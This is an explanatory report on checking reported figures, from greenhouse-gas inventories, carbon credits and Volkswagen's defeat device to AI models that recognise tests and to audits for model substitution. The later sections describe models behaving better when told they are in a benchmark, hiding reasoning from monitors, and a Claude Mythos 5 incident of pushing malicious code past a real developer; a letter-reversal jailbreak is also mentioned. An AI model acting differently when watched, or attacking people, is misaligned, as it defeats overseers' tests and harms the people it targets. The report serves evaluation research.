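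China has not accepted that its cuts fell short. In September 2026 its deputy environment minister, Xu Bijiu, said it had destroyed 17,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year over the past five years (陈, 2026, *China übertrifft Ziele zur Eindämmung von Treibhausgasen*). China told the treaty's secretariat that its factories generated about 19,200 tonnes in 2023. If eastern China alone released 5,600 tonnes, the factories can have kept at most 13,600 out of the air. The minister's figure could still be right for 2023 if the factories generated more than they reported or if much of the gas came from some other process. Experts have looked for such a process and found only small ones. After the reported destruction, all known sources worldwide emit between 1,600 and 3,700 tonnes in total.

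Countries other than China also report figures that don't match measurements of the air. Seven countries in north-western Europe, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, together released about 150 tonnes in 2023 but had reported 20 for 2022. Australia released less than it reported. These differences are tiny compared with the global gap, but they suggest that inventories of this gas are inaccurate even where nobody suspects cheating.

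An atmospheric total can show that the reports are wrong, but not who is responsible. All the regional estimates for 2023 add up to only 43 percent of world emissions. No station can adequately measure emissions from India, which reported zero, or from Russia, whose reported emissions in 2020 and 2021 were about as large as China's. Both countries' reports could be accurate. The measurements also cannot show whether a factory's operators lied, ran a faulty incinerator or used a bad formula.

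Scientists can measure a single factory's emissions if they can work close to it. analytica-world's *Greenhouse gas HFC-23* describes an experiment in which researchers released a known amount of a harmless tracer gas beside a Teflon factory, then measured the tracer and the factory's HFC-23 about 25 kilometres away. The wind dilutes the two gases equally, so if half as much HFC-23 as tracer arrives, the factory must be releasing HFC-23 at half the rate of the tracer. The resulting paper, *Effective realization of abatement measures can reduce HFC-23 emissions* (2024), found that burning HFC-23 can work well, so operators of factories with high emissions cannot easily claim that reducing them is impossible.

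Governments have been slow to act on the gap. It was among the most heated topics at the treaty's 2024 meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. In November 2026 the members encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that lack them. Most of the missing emissions will therefore stay hard to locate.

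### Methane: a wrong average can look like under-reporting

Methane escapes from wells, pipelines and storage tanks at hundreds of thousands of places, too many to measure individually. The US EPA therefore relies heavily on emission factors, such as an average leak per gas well. Researchers have disputed its totals for more than a decade. In 2018 Ramón Alvarez of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, and his colleagues estimated that the American oil and gas industry had released 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60 percent more than in the EPA's inventory. They scaled up ground measurements from individual sites and checked them against aircraft data. They suggested that the emission factors missed methane released when equipment malfunctions.

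A newer survey, *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger gap. It analysed 32 flights over 12 oil and gas regions that together supply 70 percent of onshore production in the contiguous United States. MethaneAIR, a spectrometer on a jet flying at 12 kilometres, mapped methane in the air below. The team used these maps and wind data to calculate emissions, then subtracted estimates for farms, landfills and coal mines. Oil and gas sites in these regions released about 7.9 million tonnes of methane a year, about five times the EPA's figure of 1.6 million for the same areas.

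The fivefold gap applies only to the regions where the jet flew, not to American emissions as a whole. The EPA attributes another 6.1 million tonnes to the other onshore regions, though they supply only 30 percent of production. If that figure is right, the national total is 14 million tonnes, or 1.8 times the EPA's 7.7 million. If it is too high, the national gap is smaller still. MacKay and colleagues think the EPA's factors may not suit every region, an error that would assign methane to the wrong places even if the total were correct.

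Their own estimate has limits too. Each flight lasted about two hours, in daylight, and the team covered some regions only once. The EPA's figures were for 2020 and the flights took place in 2023, but emissions are unlikely to have changed enough to explain the difference. The results mostly agree with other surveys, including one, described by Carbon Mapper, in which Stanford University and several partners used about a million aerial observations.

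A satellite with similar instruments extended the comparison to the rest of the world. The Environmental Defense Fund launched MethaneSAT in March 2024 and lost contact with it in June 2025. By then it had measured 45 regions that account for half of the world's onshore oil and gas production. Overall, emissions were 50 percent higher than in two widely used inventories, the EPA's and a global one called EDGAR. They were three times the inventory estimates where gas makes up at least a fifth of the energy produced, but 30 percent below them in regions that produce mainly oil. Unsuitable emission factors explain errors in both directions better than deliberate underreporting does, because companies trying to look clean would hardly have pushed the estimates for oil regions too high.

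Instruments can also miss emissions or measure them inaccurately. The International Energy Agency's *Recent insights from methane emissions studies* reports that when researchers released known amounts of methane at five sites, estimates from different technologies differed by up to a factor of ten. The agency also describes Tanager-1, a satellite with a 90 percent chance of detecting a leak of about 100 kilograms an hour. Fixed sensors at 940 American sites suggest that 80 to 90 percent of the methane there escapes at lower rates. A search for large plumes could therefore miss most of the gas. MethaneAIR and MethaneSAT avoid part of this problem by also measuring diffuse methane across a whole region.

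The measurements have changed practice in some places. Canada has begun to use atmospheric data in its official inventory, and MacKay and colleagues report that the gap there has narrowed considerably. In the United States, a senator took up the satellite's findings on the country's largest oil field. According to Gizmodo's *Feds are downplaying methane leaks in America's biggest oil field*, the EPA replied that the satellite's measurements did not cover the same period as any emissions data it had published, and did not say whether it would update its figures.

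### How verifiers work in the EU Emissions Trading System

Air measurements are of little use for checking a particular European power station's carbon dioxide emissions, because nearby forests, soils and traffic also emit or absorb the gas. The EU Emissions Trading System depends on verifiers instead. A 2018 EU regulation on accreditation and verification sets out their work.

The verifier starts by studying the plant and deciding where its report is most likely to be wrong. It then normally visits the site and checks that the operator follows the monitoring plan the authority approved and that the meters are properly calibrated. It traces a sample of the reported figures back to meter readings, laboratory results and fuel invoices. The operator has to correct any misstatement the verifier finds. Errors block a clean opinion if they reach 5 percent of the total, or 2 percent for plants that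 emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year, though smaller errors can also block one. A colleague who took no part in the work reviews the file before the verifier signs. If the verifier can't approve the report, the authority makes its own cautious estimate of the emissions.

The operator chooses and pays the verifier, as factories did in Gujarat, but European verifiers face more supervision than the auditors in Gujarat did. National accreditation bodies watch verifiers at work and can suspend them, and a lead auditor must take a break after five years with the same operator. Gillenwater, who calls such a body the "fifth party", thinks this is still not enough. He wants the regulator's own staff to join the audit team, because a regulator that leaves all the checking to others cannot judge the quality of the data. The EU rules do not require random backchecks like those in Gujarat.

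Verification probably works better here than it would for methane leaks, because most of the emissions come from burning fuel. Each tonne of carbon that burns completely becomes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a verifier can calculate a plant's emissions quite accurately from the amount of fuel it burned and the fuel's carbon content. The verifier can check the amount of fuel against the supplier's invoices, which the plant did not write. Confirming that the operator followed the method is therefore nearly the same as confirming that the reported emissions are correct.

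In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph wants AI regulators to use a similarly countable quantity by requiring developers to hold permits for the computing power behind their largest training runs. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm". An accurate count of computing power would not confirm a developer's claim that its model is safe, and outside signs of harm, such as crashes or break-ins that victims notice, reveal only some of what goes wrong.

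### Carbon credits: the right procedure and the wrong answer

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that a project has kept out of the air or removed from it. The buyer uses it to offset a tonne of its own emissions. To calculate the credits, the project's developer compares what happened with a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project. Nobody can measure a baseline, so organisations that issue credits publish approved methods for estimating it. Verifiers check that the developer applied the method correctly.

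Suppose an approved method predicts that a forest will lose 1,000 hectares of trees without protection. With the project in place, the forest loses 200, so the developer earns credits for 800 hectares. A verifier confirms from satellite images that the loss was 200 and that the developer followed the method. But if the forest would have lost only 300 hectares without the project, the project saved 100, and seven out of eight credits represent no saved forest. The verifier checked the procedure correctly, but the buyer took this to mean that the project had saved 800 hectares.

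In an early case, factories in developing countries earned credits under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism until 2014 for destroying the greenhouse gas HFC-23, and verifiers checked the amounts. The factories did destroy the gas, approaching 10,000 tonnes a year in 2010 and 2011, mostly in China. In those years, emissions calculated from the reports agreed well with those estimated from air measurements. The two diverged from 2015, after the scheme had ended. Because the credits and the verification stopped at about the same time, the timing can't be used to determine which of them had kept the reports accurate.

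Destroying a gas reduces emissions only if the factory would have made that gas anyway. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015), Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that Russian plants in a related UN scheme produced far more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. A verifier could have measured every tonne correctly and still approved credits for gas that the plants had made in order to destroy.

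Several studies have tried to estimate how many credits represent real reductions. In 2016 Martin Cames and colleagues at the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, reviewed the Clean Development Mechanism for the European Commission. They judged that 85 percent of the projects they covered were unlikely to have produced reductions that would not have happened anyway and were as large as the credits claimed. Only 2 percent were highly likely to have done so. The researchers based these judgements on the economics and methods of each type of project, and did not remeasure each project.

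Thales West and colleagues tested forest projects more directly in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (2023). They studied 26 project sites in six countries. For each, they combined similar unprotected areas into an artificial comparison forest that had lost trees at the same pace before the project began. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough data, they estimated that about 6 percent of the expected credits corresponded to real reductions.

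*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), by Benedict Probst and colleagues, gives the broadest estimate. It combined existing studies of projects that had issued about a fifth of all credits and concluded that less than 16 percent of those credits represented real emission reductions. The share was 11 percent for efficient cooking stoves, 25 percent for avoided deforestation and 68 percent for HFC-23 destruction. It found no significant reductions from Chinese wind farms, which investors would probably have built anyway. HFC-23 projects may have done best because factories had little reason to burn the gas without payment, so even a crude baseline was roughly right. The sample was not random, so the other four-fifths of credits could be better or worse.

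Verra, which runs the largest voluntary credit programme and had certified many of the forest projects, rejected the findings of West and colleagues, which had circulated before publication. It argued that their comparison forests did not reflect the particular causes of deforestation around each project, such as a new road or a growing town nearby. The objection is reasonable, because comparison forests, like the developers' baselines, only estimate how much forest would have been lost without the project. But those estimates would have to be wrong by a very large amount, and mostly in the same direction, for the original credits to be justified. In November 2023 Verra replaced its old methods for these projects with one that uses regional deforestation data and gives developers much less choice over the baseline.

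Reviewing the methods used to issue carbon credits can catch problems that checks of individual projects miss. In August 2024 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, a body that sets quality standards for credits, refused its label to the existing methods for renewable-energy projects because they did not test strictly enough whether a project needed the money. Credits issued under those methods made up about a third of the unused credits on the voluntary market. Methods are also a problem for newer projects that remove carbon dioxide from the air. CCCEP's *Strengthening MRV standards for greenhouse gas removals to improve climate change governance* describes a patchwork of inconsistent rules for measuring these removals, which makes different kinds of removal hard to compare, and recommends that governments consider setting minimum standards by law.

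## Volkswagen's emissions tests and AI models that recognise a test

The laboratories that tested Volkswagen's diesel cars measured the exhaust correctly, but software in the cars detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted. By contrast, auditors in Gujarat wrote down false readings, and verifiers of forest credits relied on poor baselines. Like the Volkswagen software, some AI models can detect that they are probably being tested, so a safety test may give misleading results even if the testers do everything right.

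### The laboratory and the road

A manufacturer that wants to sell a car in the United States must certify to the EPA that the car meets the emission limits. In the standard test, the car runs on rollers while instruments collect its exhaust. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds that begins with a cold start, continues with a longer phase with the engine warm, and repeats the first part after a ten-minute pause. The fixed pattern makes cars comparable, but it also means that every manufacturer knows the test in advance.

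Volkswagen's problem was nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Diesel engines produce more of them than petrol engines, and adjusting a diesel to emit less tends to increase soot or fuel consumption. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that the EPA decided in 1999 to hold diesels to the same limits as petrol cars, and that some in the industry doubted that diesels could comply. A car that ran its emissions controls fully only during laboratory tests could pass them without giving up performance or fuel economy on the road.

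The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, knew that some European diesels passed the laboratory test but polluted heavily on the road. It hoped to show European lawmakers that the cleaner diesels sold in the United States did better, and was not looking for cheating there. It hired West Virginia University for about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), and the university's engineers tested three cars in the spring of 2013.

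For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted two Volkswagens and a BMW with portable instruments and drove them around California. The two Volkswagens also went through the standard test at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator. The legal limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

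| Grams of nitrogen oxides per km | Volkswagen with a catalyst that traps the gas | Volkswagen with urea injection | BMW with urea injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard laboratory test | 0.022 | 0.016 | – |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | – |
| San Francisco streets | – | 0.815 | 0.053 |

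Both Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory. On the road, the first emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed close to the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the allowed amount. A large excess in one kind of driving therefore does not prove that a car has cheating software.

The engineers had ruled out several simpler explanations. When they ran the portable instruments alongside the laboratory's own on one of the Volkswagens, the portable ones measured 0.015 grams and the laboratory's measured 0.018, a far smaller difference than the gap on the road. Neither car showed a fault code. The road tests also began with warm engines, which should have favoured the cars, since exhaust catalysts work poorly when cold. Over nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, the second Volkswagen averaged six times the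 limit but dropped below it while cruising on flat highway, so its equipment could work outside the laboratory.

Thompson and colleagues suggested that the catalyst might be too small, or that the car might inject too little urea so that the tank would last longer. They did not accuse anyone, and they confined their conclusions to the three cars.

### Why the official tests missed it

The ICCT sent the results to CARB and the EPA and alerted Volkswagen, which blamed a software problem and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. According to a timeline from the university's engine centre, CAFEE (2019), the regulators kept investigating and demanded an explanation, and on 3 September 2015 Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB that the cars contained a "defeat device". American law uses this term for parts that bypass a car's emission controls, which it forbids. DieselNet's *US EPA, California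 notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that three generations of the engine had a second set of control settings meant to run only during certification tests.

The EPA made the case public on 18 September. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that about 482,000 cars had emissions of up to 40 times the standard in normal driving. Cars with larger engines from the same group brought the American total to about 590,000, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

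In the United States, manufacturers had to test cars already in use, and the EPA retested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci notes that neither programme found a problem with the Volkswagens. More of the same tests would not have helped, because each additional car would have detected the test and passed. A larger fine would also have achieved little, because the chance of being caught was close to zero.

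Gujarat's remedy of making auditors independent of the companies they check would have failed here as well. CARB's laboratory did not depend on Volkswagen for business, but it still measured clean exhaust. The European system relied more heavily on government testing before sale, and it also missed the software. Regulators already knew about this kind of cheating. The EPA had accused manufacturers of using defeat devices since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973 and seven makers of truck engines in 1998, yet its routine checks gave the cars the same kind of test that the software had been written to detect.

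### Road tests after the scandal

A week after going public, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks and might test cars in non-standard ways. European officials had started earlier. A year before the scandal broke, a report by the ICCT (2014) compiled road measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips. Most of the European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was already drafting a road test.

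That test took effect from 2017. Governments in Europe, the United States, China, India and South Korea now measure emissions in real driving, before a car goes on sale or during its life, according to the ICCT. EU countries must also carry out a minimum number of independent tests each year.

Later measurements suggest that the problem went far beyond Volkswagen. The ICCT reviewed results for European diesels built before road testing began and found "suspicious" levels of nitrogen oxides in 77 to 100 percent of tests and vehicle averages, depending on the group of cars. The ICCT set the threshold for suspicion itself, based on what a properly working engine should emit. High emissions alone also don't show what a car's software does. In 2025, the ICCT estimated that 16 million cars with suspicious emissions were still in use in Europe. Even some diesels certified to the newest standards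 emit two to four times the limit. Road testing has probably removed the worst excesses, but manufacturers can design cars for its conditions too.

### How often AI models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, and 0.95 on transcripts of models carrying out tasks with software tools, according to The Decoder.

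Without prompting, newer models raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reported an example in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96 percent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

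The 96 percent figure is striking, but it only shows how often the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. A model that did so just as often in ordinary use would score as high without being able to tell tests from ordinary use. To show that the model can distinguish them, testers would also need the rate in ordinary use.

### The same task under a different name

An experiment on a related ability, recognising the user, did include a comparison group. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published it in August 2026 with Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which puts a logged-in user's email address into the text that the model reads. They supplied 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. By including the unknown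 AI workers, the researchers could separate the effect of a famous name from that of an employer.

Claude received the same four kinds of task under each identity, with about 100 items of each kind. It chose what to do in ethical dilemmas and said how confident it was that it would really act that way, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to possibly harmful requests. The right response to any of these tasks should not depend on who is asking.

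On average, Claude treated famous AI people slightly differently from ordinary users. Its confidence in its own actions was 1.4 percentage points lower for them, its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The rate of outright refusals did not change much. The differences were far larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence was 5 points lower, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that she or anyone else had sought this, and consider it almost certainly an accident of training.

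They then compared her name with ordinary ones on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, significantly so in 16. Over successive versions, the models largely stopped mentioning the user in their written reasoning, but the shifts in behaviour remained. Claude Opus 4.5 had mentioned recognising the user in 30 percent of its reasoning texts, and the Chinese model GLM-4.6 in 64 percent. In the latest GPT and Claude models, the figure was below 3 percent. "For newer models, that's actually no longer visible," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception and still mentioned the user 63 percent of the time.

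This matters because testers often search a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and trust the result more when they find none. Anthropic chose the main cases in a July 2026 audit from transcripts where the model did not mention being in an evaluation, and acknowledged that this was far from sufficient. AISI's tests also give reason to rely less on written reasoning. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

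The Transluce results do not yet show that safety tests are wrong. Most of the tasks involved giving opinions and predictions rather than doing real work. In small pilot runs on more objective questions, such as whether a transcript showed a model gaming its task, the user's name made no detectable difference. But Claude was also slightly more self-doubting with unknown employees of AI organisations than with ordinary users, and such employees run many safety tests. A company could therefore publish results with a small bias of this kind without knowing it.

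### When recognition changes behaviour

Direct evidence that models behave better when they believe they are in a test is recent and fairly limited. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with an extra line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share fell to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 percent against 53). The effect on Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. OpenAI has reported a related effect in its own tests, where its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

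Anthropic's investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a second model then scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It did so in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company hardly estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43 percent figure cannot tell whether to trust the safety results a little less or a lot less. The same gap limits the company's risk reports.

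Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code past a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real.

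Newer models did better in the same kind of situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Either would produce the same good score, so the score is not evidence for one over the other.

### Where the comparison with Volkswagen fails

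Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that detected emissions tests. Regulators could demand an explanation, and people at the company knew the answer. An AI model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and its developers may be as uncertain as outsiders about how this affects its behaviour. Asking whether a developer cheated will often be the wrong question, and punishing it for an effect it neither planned nor knew about would deter little. A company that tunes a special version of a model for a public leaderboard comes closer to what Volkswagen did.

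The evidence about AI models is also weaker. Engineers measured the same gas from the Volkswagens in the laboratory and on the road, and compared both figures with a legal limit. Most of the AI evidence concerns whether models recognise a test, and a model that recognises one may not behave any differently.

### Sampling ordinary use

The closest AI equivalent of a road test would be examining what a model does in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's article that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must sample the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being audited. Steinhardt is not convinced, saying that sampling random interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

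The history of Volkswagen supports both of them. Road measurements exposed what years of laboratory tests had missed, but only after the company had been selling the cars for several years. Finding the problem late was still well worth it because the pollutant does its damage gradually, but it might not be for a rare and severe failure. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including a case. A 95 percent chance takes a sample of about 300,000, and reviewers would still have to notice the case.

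So sampling can't replace tests before release, because those tests can put a model in situations that have not yet come up in use. Sampling can still show whether common behaviour in the tests matches common behaviour outside them, and Steinhardt's objection doesn't apply to that use. Access is a harder problem. West Virginia University needed only cars, instruments and a road, but records of ordinary conversations with an AI model belong to the company and concern its customers' private affairs. An auditor would therefore probably have to rely on the company to draw the sample.

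Outsiders can already run the same task with and without a cue that it is a test, as peralice did, or under different names, as Transluce did. These comparisons need no private data and measure how much the change affects the model's behaviour, and in which direction. They cover only the cues that testers think to vary, and a model may be responding to others.

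## Model versions: is the model served the one named and tested?

Giving a model the same task twice, with and without a cue, is informative only if the same model answers both times. People who use an AI model over the internet can't see which model answers, so they rely on the seller to run the one it names. They also usually assume that the developer's published safety tests were done on that model. Either assumption can be wrong on its own. A seller may send requests for an expensive model to a cheaper one (model substitution). Or a developer may run the model it names but change its hidden instructions after the safety tests, so the published results no longer apply to what users get.

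### Unofficial resellers

The clearest evidence of model substitution comes from unofficial resellers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell in some countries, including China, and researchers there often buy access through third parties. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced 17 such services through the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Between September and December 2025, they tested three popular resellers, comparing eight models from each with the official versions. This covered 24 reseller endpoints (addresses where software can reach a particular model).

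The audit mainly used LLMmap, a fingerprint test that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the replies with a database of known models' replies to find the closest match. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. The audit also reported three endpoints where the model matched but the replies deviated considerably. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

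A few of the mismatches may be errors. In a trial with endpoints whose models were known, LLMmap identified the model correctly 96 percent of the time, so about one mistake in 24 would be normal. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little reason to give customers a better model than they paid for, though one charged about seven times the official price for the older model it advertised. The test may confuse close relatives, but that would not explain why a model advertised as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B.

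All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test, yet they showed the largest drop in quality. The model answered 83.82 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues do not establish the cause, but hidden instructions or a limit on how much the model may write could have this effect. On a set of science questions, the text that the resellers' GPT-5 returned was worth only 36 to 52 percent as much as the official service's text, with both valued at official prices.

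Safety results also differed. One attack disguises a harmful request by reversing the letters in a sentence. It raised the harmfulness score of the official Gemini-2.5-flash to 0.90 out of 1, but raised the score of the resellers' versions to only about 0.67. A researcher who tested the model through a reseller would have reported it as safer than it is.

None of this shows that OpenAI or Google substitutes models. The audit used their own services as the baseline and did not test whether those services ran the models they named. The resellers break the official providers' terms of service, and 15 of the 17 belong to individuals who give no verifiable identity. All 17 often change where they get their models without properly telling customers, so even an honest reseller may not know what it is selling. An official provider runs its own models and has contracts and a reputation to lose.

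### Comparing samples of answers

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that simple checks from outside work badly. Asking a model what it is usually reveals only its family and developer, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changes the answer. A standard exam may not reveal a substitution, since a compressed copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8 percent on one where the original scored 78.2. A dishonest seller can also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the real model, much as Volkswagen's software turned on the pollution controls for emissions tests.

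A buyer also can't run the claimed model themselves and expect identical text. Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness and sent 100 queries to several commercial services, and no service's answers all matched those from their own copy. Different graphics chips (GPUs) and server software round numbers slightly differently, which can change a word and then the text after it.

An auditor therefore has to compare many answers statistically. In a two-sample test, the auditor collects one sample from a trusted copy of the claimed model and another from the endpoint, then asks whether both could have come from the same source. A common version measures the distance between the samples as

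D² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the endpoint, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two from the endpoint, but one from each agree at only 9. Then D² = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether 6 is large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two samples at random, perhaps a thousand times, and recalculates D² each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the endpoint behaves differently.

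This test weakens quickly when a provider replaces the model for only some requests. If a share ρ of the answers comes from the substitute, the true D² shrinks to ρ² times its full value. At 10 percent substitution, a D² of 6 falls to 0.06, which random variation can easily hide. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from Llama models with answers from copies compressed to 8-bit numbers, which are cheaper to run. When 20 percent of the answers came from the compressed copy, the test flagged the mixture about 5 percent of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider. For smaller models, it rarely detected even complete substitution.

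Some providers return log probabilities, which show how likely each token was according to the model. Cai and colleagues found that these give a much stronger signal of which model is being served. But in March 2025 Anthropic returned none, and OpenAI returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Providers can also stop returning them to avoid scrutiny.

### When one request in ten goes to a cheaper model

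Suppose a provider sends 10 percent of requests to a cheaper model, and an auditor makes 200 requests. About 20 answers will come from the substitute, or between 12 and 28 in most audits. The rest will come from the claimed model, so any average over all 200 will be close to normal. The auditor is more likely to detect the substitution by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write.

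Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, do this with likelihood scoring. They run their own copy of the claimed model over each answer and calculate how surprising that model finds every token. A token with probability q has a surprisal of −log q, so rare choices score high. They then compare an answer's total surprisal with what the model would expect of its own writing:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

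where s is the surprisal of each token, H is its expected value at that point and σ² is its variance. An answer from the claimed model should score near zero, and one above 3 is suspicious.

If scores from honest providers followed a normal curve exactly, only about a quarter of audits of those providers would include at least one score above 3. In practice, honest providers produce more of these scores because they run the same model with different settings and instructions, which change the text it generates. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of words is, and other settings penalise repetition. Providers also add hidden system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message.

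Mei and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They first find the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch average zero, since a changed setting tends to shift all the answers together. Then they count the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, they simulate honest audits under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings and use the strictest threshold that any combination requires. For short answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the auditor raises an alarm only if eight or more answers score above 3. If the substitute supplies 20 of the 200 answers, about two in five of those must score that high for a typical audit to catch it.

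The number of answers that look odd depends on how closely the substitute resembles the claimed model. The table gives the share of 200-request audits that detected a 10 percent substitution for Qwen3.8-27B. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and were generated with fixed settings, while long answers had up to 400 tokens and were generated with the provider's usual settings.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
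|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative that is cheaper to run | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

Across these tests and similar ones on Google's Gemma-4-31B, the method caught at least 69 percent of substitutions in 13 of 16 combinations. When the outside host served the previous version, doubling the requests to 400 raised the detection rate to 62 percent for short answers and 93 percent for long ones. The extra requests did not help with long answers from the developer's own service, where the detection rate stayed at 7 percent or below even when a quarter of the requests went to the substitute. A provider could therefore keep an old version running for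 some customers without being detected.

An audit takes a few minutes on a GPU and costs less than 16 US cents in fees, so a buyer could repeat it often. However, Mei and colleagues simulated the substitutions by mixing answers from known models and did not catch a provider making one. Their method also requires the claimed model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders can download the weights of Qwen and Gemma but not those of Claude, GPT or Gemini, so they can't use the method to check the best-known commercial models.

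### False accusations

An audit that flags honest providers would soon lose its value, and hidden system prompts make such false flags likely. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a standard two-sample test wrongly flagged honest providers that had added system prompts 67 percent of the time, and a test based on ranking answers did so 53 percent of the time. API-TAIL wrongly flagged ordinary honest endpoints in at most 6.9 percent of audits, but one provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of their list of legitimate settings, their method flagged Qwen's own developer in 27 percent of audits with short answers.

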